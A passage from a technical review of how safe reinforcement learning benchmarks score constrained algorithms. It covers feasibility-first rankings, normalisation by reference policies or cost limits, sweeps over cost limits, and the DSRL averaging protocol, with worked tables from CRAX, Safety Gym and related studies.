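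The last column gives a method no credit for return on tasks where it breaks the limit, and none for standing still. But a method loses no more on an unsafe task than on one where it did nothing. Method A comes first, and would still do so if its cost on the fourth task were 800. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a related measure, the "safe goal count", which counts the goals that the agent reaches while keeping its costs within their limits. This count stays comparable when the layout changes, whereas the return may change because the safe route is longer.

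The result of feasibility first also depends on where the rule is applied. If the mean cost over all tasks has to be within the limit, A and C both pass, and A wins on return. If every task has to be within the limit, only C passes. If the rule is applied to each task separately, A wins three tasks and C wins one.

### Wins and safe tasks in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues use this last version in CRAX. The benchmark has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In three tasks, a Point robot reaches goals, circles a centre or pushes a block. In the others, a humanoid has to keep to a speed limit or stay under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker avoids hazard zones on its path, a six-legged "spider" walks with some feet off the ground, and a robot arm reaches for targets. The levels of each task differ in one main parameter. For example, the spider has to keep two feet off the ground at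 Level 1 and four at Level 3.

Each algorithm was trained ten times on each of the 24 combinations, for 500 million steps per run. An algorithm is safe if its average cost is below 25, and the safe algorithm with the highest return wins the task. The comparison includes three algorithms not yet described. PPOCost subtracts cost from reward. PPOSauté adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations. CRPO improves return while the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost otherwise.

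Tomilin and colleagues published the wins and the safe percentages. The other columns are calculated from the returns and costs they list for each task. "Safe return" is an algorithm's return divided by the winner's, set to zero on tasks where the algorithm was unsafe, and averaged over all 24 tasks.

| Algorithm | Wins | Safe | Safe if 5% over is allowed | Mean excess | Worst task's cost | Safe return |
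|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 79% | 0.57 | 29.0 | 0.58 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 92% | 0.39 | 32.5 | 0.40 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 83% | 1.0 | 36.3 | 0.30 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 100% | 0.01 | 25.3 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 12% | 201 | 1,244.7 | 0.12 |
| PID variant | 1 | 79% | 96% | 0.17 | 26.5 | 0.48 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 50% | 47 | 418.0 | 0.39 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 25% | 98 | 480.5 | 0.18 |

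P3O has the most wins, while PPO-Lagrangian is safe on the most tasks. The two counts differ because a win requires the top return, so a method that is safe but has the second-highest return on every task has no wins. PPO-Lagrangian often finished well within the cost limit with a modest return. On Point Goal at Level 2, it had a return of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. The win count also doesn't penalize a method for being unsafe on other tasks. P3O exceeded the limit on all three levels of Point Push and Point Circle, but this only ruled it out of winning those six tasks. Even unconstrained PPO has as many wins as PPO-Lagrangian.

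P3O and PPO-Lagrangian have nearly equal safe returns, at 0.58 and 0.55. FOCOPS drops from second place to fourth on this measure, behind the PID variant. It was safe on 20 tasks, but on ten of them its return was less than a fifth of the winner's. On Humanoid Velocity at Level 1, for example, its return was 228 and the winner's was 2,443. Its safe percentage therefore partly reflects robots that barely learned to move. An algorithm can also win a task with almost no return. P3O won Spider Lift at Level 3 with a return of 0.1 because every other safe algorithm scored 0.0.

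The safe percentage also does not measure the size of a failure. At Level 1, PPO-Lagrangian and PPOCost were each safe on seven of eight tasks. PPO-Lagrangian failed on Point Circle with a cost of 25.3, and PPOCost failed on Point Push with a cost of 150.8.

Hard cut-offs make the ranking sensitive to tiny differences. On Point Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 against 34.3) but lost because its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian's 24.9 was just under it. Tomilin and colleagues put the uncertainty of a ten-run average at about 5% even on their easiest tasks, so these two costs are indistinguishable. If algorithms could exceed the limit by 5%, the PID variant would be safe on 96% of tasks instead of 79%. P3O would still lead with all eight of its wins, but the order behind it would change, with CRPO gaining two wins to tie FOCOPS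 at five and PPO-Lagrangian dropping to one.

Averaging costs across tasks before applying the rule would have hidden most of these failures. CRPO's mean cost over the 24 tasks is 18.3, which is within the limit, although it failed to stay below 25 on ten of them.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), an earlier benchmark with the same first author, puts feasibility first in a similar way. It tested six algorithms on six tasks built on the video game Doom, again at three levels, and highlighted the best safe return for each task, or the lowest cost where no algorithm was safe. Differences in cost within the limit don't affect the ranking. On one Level 1 task, where the agent collects weapons without overloading itself, the PID variant had a return of 8.99 at a cost of 49.79 and ranked above P3O, which had 8.60 at 40.72, though someone who cares about every unit of cost might prefer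 P3O.

### What it means when PPO wins

PPO won Humanoid Height at Level 1 with a cost of 20.2 and Walker Pathway at Level 2 with a cost of 21.8, but it learned nothing about safety in either case. The behaviour that earned the most reward happened to incur less cost than the limit allowed, so the limit did not constrain PPO. The same was true of Walker Pathway at Level 1, although P3O won that task.

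These tasks can still show whether constrained algorithms give up return unnecessarily. On Walker Pathway at Level 2, PPO earned 40% more than the best constrained algorithm, so the constrained algorithms sacrificed return that the limit did not require them to. But all eight algorithms were safe on all three tasks, so these tasks provide no evidence that an algorithm can enforce a limit. They also account for all of the 12% of tasks on which PPO was safe. Without them, PPO would have no wins and be safe on 0% of tasks, while P3O would have seven wins and be safe on 67%. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by checking, before they compare constrained algorithms, that an unconstrained agent exceeds the limit on every task.

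Safety Gym's formula fails on tasks like these. If PPO is within the limit, the denominator of the normalised violation becomes $\varepsilon$, or one millionth, so an algorithm that exceeds the limit by one unit of cost scores one million. One such run among 54 would raise the average violation by about 18,500. The problem did not occur in Safety Gym's own table, where PPO's average violation was 1.0, but it could plausibly occur elsewhere. On Humanoid Height at Level 1, where PPO stayed within the limit, Tomilin and colleagues also trained soft actor-critic (SAC), another algorithm that ignores cost. SAC exceeded the limit, so the formula would have given it a score of one million for every unit over.

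### The choice of reference

Less extreme versions of this effect are common. PPO exceeded the CRAX limit by 11.7 on Walker Pathway at Level 3 and by 1,219.7 on Humanoid Velocity at Level 2. If CRAX used Safety Gym's formula with PPO as the reference policy, one unit of excess would count about a hundred times as much on the walker task as on the humanoid task. The reference policy therefore weights the tasks, though nobody chose those weights deliberately.

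Dividing by PPO's excess cost can also make harder tasks look safer. CPO's normalised violation in Safety Gym was 0.757 on the nine Level 1 tasks and 0.428 on the nine Level 2 tasks, which have many more hazards. The lower score doesn't show that CPO behaved more safely at Level 2, because PPO's costs jump at that level, which makes the denominator larger. If PPO's excess was more than about 1.8 times as large at Level 2 as at Level 1, CPO's own excess rose too.

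Dividing a policy's cost by the cost limit avoids the need for a reference policy. Researchers do this in offline safe reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded episodes. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the standard protocol of the DSRL benchmark (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), in which a policy counts as safe if its mean episodic cost divided by the limit is at most 1. Return is scaled so that 0 is the lowest return of any episode in the dataset and 1 is the highest, which gives all researchers who use the same dataset the same scale. However, the highest return may come from an episode that broke the limit, so a safe policy may be unable to score 1.

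Dividing by the limit brings back the differences in scale that Safety Gym's formula removes. The three Humanoid Velocity tasks account for 61% of PPO's total excess in CRAX, and they would dominate any average of excess divided by the limit. That weighting is appropriate if one unit of cost represents the same harm in every task. If the designers chose the size of each task's cost signal for convenience, a task with a large signal should not get extra weight, and scaling by a reference policy makes more sense.

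Return depends on the reference as well. In Safety Gym, CPO's normalised return was 1.005 with the Point robot, 0.794 with Car and 0.552 with the four-legged Doggo, which suggests that it copes worse as the robot gets harder to control. TRPO did better than PPO with Point (1.436) and worse with Doggo (0.688). Dividing CPO's averages by TRPO's gives roughly 0.70, 0.69 and 0.80, so Doggo becomes CPO's best robot. (This is approximate, because a ratio of averages differs from an average of ratios.)

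*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines 72 combinations of robot, task and constraint, and uses TRPO as its reference. It caps the normalised return at 1, so exceeding TRPO's return on one task can't offset a poor return on another. Where returns are negative, it shifts all the values above zero according to the lowest value in the same experiment. An algorithm's score then depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Suppose TRPO has a return of 10 and algorithm A has 5, for a score of 0.5. If the comparison also includes an algorithm with a return of −5, and everything moves up by 5, A's score becomes 10/15, or 0.67.

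Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero and divide each algorithm's cost by TRPO's, without subtracting a limit. They report that CPO, its variant PCPO and the Lagrangian methods struggled to reach zero violations. A feasibility-first rule would put all of these algorithms in the failing group without distinguishing between them, so a zero limit needs a graded score such as cost relative to TRPO's.

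When Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly algorithms learn, they used the best final return among the constrained algorithms as the reference. They left out PPO because its return would push all the other scores towards zero on tasks where safety constraints greatly reduce return. On Humanoid Velocity at Level 1, the best safe return was only 45% of PPO's. The drawback is that the scale changes whenever somebody adds a better constrained algorithm.

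All of these ratios also rely on a return of zero meaning no progress. In CRAX's Humanoid Height task, the reward at each step is 1.0 plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. By that formula, a humanoid that crouched motionless for 1,000 steps would get a return close to 1,000, about a fifth of PPO's return at Level 1, so a normalised return of 0.2 there may represent no movement.

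### Which tasks count, and how much

An average over tasks gives each one equal weight, so by choosing the tasks, the benchmark's designers decide how much each kind of task counts. Ray and colleagues recommend six Safety Gym tasks for researchers who lack the computing power to run the full suite. Four of the six use the simple Point robot, only one uses Doggo, and only one is at Level 2.

| Algorithm | Return, 18 tasks | Return, 6 tasks | Violation, 18 tasks | Violation, 6 tasks |
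|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 1.021 | 0.593 | 0.573 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.565 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.026 | 0.056 |

On the six tasks, CPO appears to match PPO's return, and both Lagrangian methods score more than 50% higher than they do on all 18. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods rank in the same order on both sets, so the six tasks are enough for a quick comparison. But a paper that reports results on only six tasks can't compare them with published averages for all 18.

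Averages over 18 tasks also hide where an algorithm fails. CPO's average violation was 0.593 overall, but 0.353 with the Point robot, 0.361 with Car and 1.065 with Doggo. With Doggo, it exceeded the limit by slightly more than an algorithm that ignores cost.

Similar tasks provide less evidence than the same number of dissimilar ones. CRAX counts three levels of the same task as three results, but an algorithm tends to succeed or fail on all three. Six of P3O's seven failures come from Point Push and Point Circle, and three of its eight wins come from Spider Lift. FOCOPS won Point Push at every level. A suite with two more navigation tasks and two fewer walking tasks could well have put FOCOPS ahead.

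Results from different suites support this suspicion. On HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues found that the PID variant consistently met the constraints and most often outperformed the others, and they called it arguably the most effective method. On CRAX, it won only one of 24 tasks. P3O won the most tasks on CRAX but exceeded the limit in several HASARD environments. The two studies also used different implementations and settings, so the difference in tasks may not explain the whole reversal.

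A similar reversal occurs within GUARD. Based on eight selected sets of results, Zhao and colleagues write that methods with a safety layer, which corrects each action before the robot takes it, can reduce cost better than CPO and the Lagrangian methods. From averages over four other selected sets, they conclude that Lagrangian methods are the safest and safety-layer methods the least safe. They explain that safety layers work only on robots with few joints, because cost is too hard to predict on complex ones. If so, the overall rank of safety-layer methods depends mostly on the proportion of simple robots in the sample.

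Combining return and violation into a single score also requires choosing their relative weights. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems from operations research, argues that a single number can hide the trade-off. It identifies the Pareto-efficient algorithms, meaning those that no other algorithm beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. It then scores these algorithms over a range of weights and selects the one that ranks first over the largest part of that range.

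In the Safety Gym averages, the weight given to violations changes which algorithm ranks first. Suppose the score is normalised return minus $w$ times normalised violation. TRPO comes first for $w$ below about 0.58, CPO between 0.58 and 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian above that. PPO-Lagrangian never comes first, since TRPO-Lagrangian has both a higher return and a lower violation. Ranking by feasibility first amounts to using a very large $w$. This is reasonable when the limit represents a firm requirement, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* points out that whether slightly more cost is acceptable for more reward generally depends on the task. If a benchmark reports return and violation separately, readers can apply their own weight.

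### Why a method is unsafe

A benchmark table that reports a cost of 30 against a limit of 25 doesn't show which of many possible causes led to the violation. The Lagrange multiplier may be oscillating, the algorithm may predict costs badly, one run in ten may have gone wrong, or the settings may be poor.

Ray and colleagues suggest that approximation errors stop CPO from satisfying constraints on their tasks. They note that this failure contradicts the results in the original CPO paper, and infer that their tasks are harder than those CPO was previously tested on. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't test either. Ray and colleagues also warn that they tuned each class of algorithm by hand and that the results don't show the best each could do.

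Settings can affect results more than the choice of algorithm does. Tomilin and colleagues varied PPO's clip range, which controls the size of its updates, on Point Push at Level 1. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25.3 to 81.2, with its cost still just under the limit at 24.9. FOCOPS, which does not use this setting, had a return of 50.3 in the same test. FOCOPS won the main comparison on this task by a wide margin, but that comparison used a clip range of 0.3. Changing one of FOCOPS's own settings also raised its return, to 71.2 in a longer test. These tests used three runs per setting, but a threefold increase is too large to dismiss. The CRAX ranking therefore applies to the algorithms only with the settings used.

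Comparisons that change one component at a time come closer to explaining why algorithms differ. Zhao and colleagues built all their algorithms on TRPO with the same network size and training procedure, and compared pairs that differ mainly in one mechanism. In one such pair, PCPO adds a step to CPO that projects each updated policy back into the set of policies estimated to be safe. The step made behaviour much safer on the drone but often slightly less safe on other robots. This comparison links the difference in safety to the projection step, but it does not explain why the step helps a drone and not a robot arm.

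A table based on a single cost limit cannot show whether an algorithm is weak or the limit does not suit the task. CRAX uses a limit of 25 for every task, but an episode lasts 200 steps in Reacher Reach and 2,000 in Point Push. The limit therefore allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in Reacher Reach but only 0.0125 in Point Push, and an algorithm that fails at 0.0125 might easily meet a limit twice as high.

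## Limit sweeps: how results change with the cost limit

Training the same algorithm on the same task at several cost limits helps distinguish a weak algorithm from an unsuitable limit. If the algorithm fails at a limit of 10 but succeeds at 25, the strict limit is probably the problem. If it fails at every limit by a similar proportion, the algorithm or its settings are more likely at fault. Sweeps take a lot of compute because most constrained algorithms must be retrained for each limit. They also add another dimension to the results, and a careless summary can hide violations at the strictest limits.

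### Tracing the frontier

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025; revised March 2026) reports 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the four navigation tasks, the Point robot circles a centre, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the four velocity tasks, the simulated bodies Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant have to run forward as fast as they can without breaking a speed limit. Every run lasted 35 million steps, and every setting had ten seeds.

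Spoor and colleagues used no cost limit in the first 2,000 runs. They held the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ fixed throughout training, so the agent maximised return minus $\lambda$ times cost. They tested 25 values of $\lambda$, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training for each value. For each task, plotting the 25 average returns against the corresponding average costs gives an empirical Pareto frontier, an estimate of the highest return available at each level of cost.

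A short calculation explains why this works. Let $R(C)$ be the highest return achievable at an expected cost of $C$. An agent that maximises $R(C) - \lambda C$ stops where

$$\frac{dR}{dC} = \lambda ,$$

because beyond that point another unit of cost brings in less return than the penalty takes away. The multiplier is a price. A high price pushes the agent to the low-cost end of the frontier, where the curve is steep, and a low price lets it move to the flatter part. (Spoor and colleagues also rescaled the two training signals so that $\lambda = 1$ gives return and cost equal weight on any task. This makes multipliers comparable between tasks, but they no longer equal the slope in raw units.)

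The remaining 480 runs compared three ways of setting the multiplier, at two limits per task. The first was a fixed value chosen from the sweep to suit the limit. The second was ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, which updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $J_C$ is the current mean episodic cost and $\eta$ is a step size. The third was the PID variant. The limits were 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for the velocity tasks.

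The right multiplier depends on both the task and the limit. At a limit of 25, the chosen fixed value ranged from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. On Goal, it rose from 2.31 to 4.67 when the limit fell from 25 to 10.

### The slope as a measure of restrictiveness

Spoor and colleagues use the slope $dR/dC$ of the return-cost frontier to measure how restrictive a cost limit is. A slightly lower limit greatly reduces return where the frontier is steep, but where it is flat, the agent can become safer with almost no loss of return. How strict a limit of 25 is therefore depends on the slope at that limit.

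They describe three frontier shapes. On Circle, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above that. On Button, return rises at a fairly constant rate across the whole range, so every limit is about equally restrictive. On Hopper, the frontier is steep below about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The Hopper shape is odd, because a true frontier can't become steeper as cost rises. If one policy has a return of 1,000 at a cost of 20 and another has 2,000 at a cost of 400, an agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them averages 1,500 at a cost of 210. Any two policies can be mixed in this way, so the best achievable curve never dips below the straight line between two of its points. When a curve flattens and then steepens, the policies in the middle are worse than a mixture of their neighbours. Either training fell short there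 or averaging across runs distorted the curve. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing over highly variable seeds caused a related irregularity on Hopper.

The Circle frontier also fits poorly with the results of the method comparison. The fixed multiplier and the PID variant, trained at a limit of 10, finished with costs of about 4 and returns of 43.4 and 41.3. At a limit of 25, the two methods that used most of their allowance had returns of 41.8 and 46.1. If raising the cost from 4 to 20 adds so little return, then return probably rises most steeply at much lower costs than the smoothed frontier suggests.

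Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks because they depend on units. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes the frontier 100 times as steep without changing how much the limit restricts the robot. Spoor and colleagues find that the velocity tasks generally have steeper frontiers than the navigation tasks and attribute this to the different scales of return and cost, but they still conclude that the velocity tasks are more restrictive. Their results give reason for caution about that conclusion. Between its two limits, PPO-Lagrangian gained a similar amount of return per unit of cost on Goal (0.98) and Walker2d (0.76), but the stricter limit removed 71% of the return on Goal and 8% on Walker2d. The percentage of return lost is therefore more informative than the raw slope for comparing tasks.

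Spoor and colleagues point out that a steep slope measures how much return the requirement takes away, not how hard the task is to learn. An algorithm may still find the restricted behaviour quite easily. The frontier also depends on the algorithm used. In a smaller test on Circle, with 15 multipliers and five seeds, they replaced PPO with soft actor-critic and obtained a different and less favourable frontier.

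A smaller sweep on the CRAX benchmark is consistent with the theory that the frontier between return and cost flattens as cost rises. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35 and report that it adapted reliably in all environments. Lowering the limit by 10 reduced return much more than raising it by 10 increased it. A sweep can also show which limits constrain the agent. On Humanoid Height at Level 1, for example, a limit of 15 would, but the usual limit of 25 does not. Because the CRAX sweep includes only one constrained algorithm, it can't show whether the limit changes which algorithm is best.

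### The best method changes with the limit

The comparison by Spoor and colleagues can show how results change with the cost limit. The table lists the method with the highest return among those whose average cost stayed within the limit.

| Task | Stricter limit | Best safe method (return) | Looser limit | Best safe method (return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | Fixed multiplier (43.4) | 25 | PID variant (46.1) |
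| Goal | 10 | PPO-Lagrangian (6.6) | 25 | None |
| Button | 10 | PPO-Lagrangian (0.5) | 25 | PID variant (5.4) |
| Push | 10 | PPO-Lagrangian (0.6) | 25 | PID variant (5.5) |
| Hopper | 25 | PPO-Lagrangian (1,683) | 400 | PID variant (1,713) |
| Walker2d | 25 | PPO-Lagrangian (3,128) | 400 | PPO-Lagrangian (3,400) |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | PID variant (2,965) | 400 | Fixed multiplier (4,089) |
| Ant | 25 | PID variant (3,332) | 400 | PPO-Lagrangian (2,727) |

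Only Walker2d has the same winner at both limits. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method for updating the multiplier is consistently best and that the ranking depends strongly on the chosen limit.

The safety ranking also changes with the limit. At the stricter limits, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on seven of eight tasks and the PID variant met it on three. At the looser limits, PPO-Lagrangian met it on five and the PID variant on six. Testing only the stricter limits would therefore make PPO-Lagrangian look far safer, while testing only the looser ones would give the PID variant a slight edge.

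Some of these reversals are probably noise. On Goal at a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier and PPO-Lagrangian had costs of 25.48 and 25.52, only about half a unit over the limit, so "none" overstates their failure. On Ant, the best safe return fell from 3,332 to 2,727 when the limit rose from 25 to 400. Any policy that satisfies a limit of 25 also satisfies a limit of 400, so loosening the limit can't reduce the best achievable return. The drop therefore shows that training fell short of that return at the looser limit.

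The PID variant may have performed poorly under strict limits partly because its settings made the multiplier rise too slowly. PPO-Lagrangian used a step size of 0.035, while the PID variant multiplied the accumulated excess by only 0.0001. On Goal at a limit of 10, the PID variant finished with a cost of 27.5. If the multiplier changes once per 20,000-step epoch, a run has 1,750 updates, and an excess of 17 sustained throughout would raise the multiplier by about 3. Starting from 1, it would reach about 4, still below the fixed value of 4.67 that suited this limit. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID configuration, with the derivative term switched off, so their results don't establish that PID control generally performs poorly under strict limits.

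### Choosing which limits to test

Benchmarks often apply one limit to every task. This is convenient, but the same limit tests very different things on different tasks. At a limit of 10, PPO-Lagrangian had returns on the four navigation tasks of 42.4 on Circle, 6.6 on Goal, 0.6 on Push and 0.5 on Button. It was the only method to meet the limit on Push and Button, but a robot that never moved would have scored almost as well. A limit of 10 therefore makes Push and Button nearly useless for comparing safe methods, while it barely affects return on Circle.

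Spoor and colleagues recommend separate limits for each task, chosen from steep and flat parts of its frontier:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 15, 40 |
| Button | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5, 400 |

The 17 recommended limits do not include the customary 25. The case for choosing limits by task is strong, but the specific values are less certain because they come from smoothed frontiers for one algorithm. The method comparison covered only five of the recommended limits, so it does not show how the three methods would rank at, for example, a limit of 150 on Button.

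The looser limits also have to stay below the cost of an unconstrained agent. On Goal, where PPO's cost was 48.2, a limit of 40 only just qualifies. If designers published a frontier with each new task, as Spoor and colleagues propose, other researchers could check this before training anything.

### The DSRL protocol

Offline safe reinforcement learning has had a standard limit sweep since 2023. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the DSRL benchmark in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks. They collected the data by training several safe algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, so each dataset contains both cautious and reckless behaviour. They criticise earlier studies for testing at a single limit and test every algorithm at three: 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and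 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym (robots) and MetaDrive (simulated driving).

The protocol uses the normalised return and cost described earlier. With $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ for the policy's measured return and episodic cost, the exact formulas are

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad \text{normalised cost} = \frac{C_\pi + \varepsilon}{d + \varepsilon}.$$

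$r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest recorded returns for the task. The published formula multiplies normalised return by 100, but the results tables use a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues keep $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ constant for each task, even when they remove some recorded episodes to make learning harder. Otherwise, deleting the best episodes would raise every algorithm's score.

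The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when the limit is zero. It never changes whether a policy passes, since normalised cost is at most 1 exactly when $C_\pi \le d$. At a limit of zero, however, the normalised cost depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. A cost of 5 gives a normalised cost of 6 if $\varepsilon = 1$ and 51 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Each number in the DSRL tables is an average over three cost limits, three seeds and 20 test episodes per policy. Liu and colleagues call an algorithm safe on a task if its average normalised cost is below 1. They compare this averaging to the area under a curve, because it summarises performance over a range of requirements.

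The rule can approve an algorithm that pays no attention to the limit. One of the baselines, BC-All, imitates all the recorded behaviour, safe or unsafe, and never uses $d$. Its episodic cost $C$ is therefore the same at all three limits, apart from random variation, and its average normalised cost on a Safety-Gymnasium task is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20} + \frac{C}{40} + \frac{C}{80}\right) \approx 0.0292\,C .$$

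On PointGoal1 the published value is 0.95, which counts as safe. Solving for $C$ gives a cost of about 32.6. This is 63% over the limit of 20, but far enough below the limits of 40 and 80 to offset the excess. Any policy that ignores the limit counts as safe if its cost is below about 34.3.

BC-All counts as safe on six of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but on four of them (PointGoal1, PointPush1, PointPush2 and CarPush2) the same calculation puts its cost above 20. These four results show that the recorded behaviour had a fairly low cost on average, but they provide no evidence that BC-All can obey a limit.

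Averaging return has a similar weakness, because it counts the return an algorithm earned at a cost limit of 20 even if the algorithm broke that limit. The highest recorded return is also in the denominator at every limit, so a normalised return of 0.4 might be the best possible at a limit of 20 but a poor result at 80. Comparing each return with the best safe return known for that limit would correct the second problem, and a frontier like those traced by Spoor and colleagues could provide the values for comparison.

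Later work follows the protocol to differing degrees. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the average over three limits and describes it as especially relevant for Lagrangian algorithms, whose behaviour depends on the limit. *FAWAC* (2024) uses limits of 10, 20 and 40 on the Bullet tasks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* tests at one strict limit per suite, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two. Using a single limit prevents a result well under a loose limit from offsetting a violation of a strict one, but it doesn't show how the method responds when the limit changes.

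### One policy for every limit

When researchers train a separate policy for each limit $d$, a sweep tests whether the algorithm can produce a suitable policy for a limit fixed in advance. Other methods train one policy that receives the limit as an input, and the sweep then tests whether the policy adjusts its behaviour when that input changes.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), one of the DSRL baselines, works in the second way. This sequence model, similar in design to a language model, predicts the next action from the recent history of an episode. During training, it also receives the return and cost still to come in the recorded episode at each step. At test time, the researcher supplies the desired return and the cost limit as starting values. If the limit is 20 and the robot incurs a cost of 3, the model's next input includes a remaining cost of 17.

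One CDT network can therefore supply results for all three DSRL limits, whereas a Lagrangian method needs a separately trained policy for each. With three seeds, the CDT results come from three trained networks and the Lagrangian results from nine, so the CDT results contain less independent evidence, and one faulty network can distort them at every limit. However, testing CDT at more limits requires only more test episodes. A researcher could test it at fifty limits to find where its cost stops tracking the limit it was given.

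Following the input is not guaranteed, because CDT learns to match a number and has no notion that cost above it is worse than cost below it. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when the match is reliable. For an ideal model with unlimited data, they bound the gap between the requested and actual values by a multiple of

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2 ,$$

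where $\varepsilon$ measures the randomness of the environment, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\alpha$ is the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting state, that have the requested return and cost. If only 1% do, $1/\alpha$ is 100. Asking for a high return at a very low cost is therefore risky when the data contain few such episodes.

The bound is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. With $H = 1{,}000$, the factor $H^2$ is a million, so the bound is uninformative unless the environment is almost perfectly predictable. Also, the inequality for cost, as stated, limits how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost, but a safety guarantee has to limit how far it can rise above it.

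Bai and colleagues respond with RCDT, a method that gives more weight to recorded episodes with high return and low cost, and penalizes predicted cost during training. The penalty uses one reference level of cost, but the policy still takes the limit as an input, so the limit can change without retraining.

In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a similar model but give up that flexibility. They choose a limit $d$ and discard all recorded episodes whose total cost exceeds it. In each episode they keep, they add a constant to the remaining-cost values so that the episode starts at $d$. With a limit of 20, an episode with a total cost of 6 now starts at 20 and ends at 14. After training, an input of 20 means "stay within 20", whereas in CDT it means "incur a cost of about 20". Su and colleagues report that their method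 met the limit on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks. But a different limit requires reprocessing the data and retraining, even though the network still has an input for cost. Because readers can't infer from the architecture alone that a method handles several limits, a paper needs to state whether the model was retrained for each one.

### When the average hides a violation

A hypothetical example shows the problem with averaging normalised cost. Two algorithms run on two tasks, each at cost limits of 20, 40 and 80, which gives six task-limit pairs.

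| | Task 1: cost at 20, 40, 80 | Task 2: cost at 20, 40, 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 10, 20, 40 | 30, 36, 60 |
| Algorithm B | 19, 38, 76 | 19, 38, 76 |

Algorithm A has a normalised cost of 0.5 at every limit on Task 1, and 1.5, 0.9 and 0.75 at the three limits on Task 2. Algorithm B has 0.95 at every limit on both tasks. A's mean is 0.775, so it is safer than B by that measure, but it exceeds one limit on Task 2 by 50%, while B stays within all of them.

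| Summary over the six pairs | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean normalised cost | 0.775 | 0.95 |
| Highest normalised cost | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Pairs within the limit | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mean excess cost | 1.67 | 0 |
| Mean excess, divided by the limit | 0.083 | 0 |

Reporting one average per task, as DSRL does, would reveal this violation, but only barely, because A's average on Task 2 is 1.05. If A's cost on Task 2 were 30 at all three limits, its average would fall to 0.875 and A would pass, even though it would still exceed the limit of 20 by as much as before.

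Dividing by the limit also affects how much each violation counts. An overshoot of 10 gives a normalised cost of 1.5 at a limit of 20 (30/20) and 1.125 at a limit of 80 (90/80), so one extra unit of cost has four times as much influence at 20 as at 80. This is appropriate when the size of the overshoot relative to the limit matters, such as when someone has carefully set the limit for each deployment. If a unit of cost is a collision with the same consequences everywhere, ten extra collisions are equally bad at both limits, and mean excess in raw units is the better measure.

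### Comparing the summaries on real results

The same disagreement occurs in the study by Spoor and colleagues. Their table of average costs covers eight tasks at two limits each, or 16 task-limit pairs. The summaries below come from this table, with each pair's excess clipped at zero before averaging.

| Method | Mean normalised cost | Pairs within the limit | Mean excess, divided by the limit |
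|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 0.70 | 9 of 16 | 0.05 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.92 | 12 of 16 | 0.01 |
| PID variant | 1.08 | 9 of 16 | 0.18 |

The fixed multiplier has the lowest mean normalised cost but exceeds seven limits, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeds four. Its mean is low because its costs are very low at the strict velocity limits. On Ant at a limit of 25, for instance, it had a cost of 0.5 and a return of −2,602, so the robot stayed within the limit but was useless. In the mean, these low costs offset a cost of 506 at Ant's limit of 400.

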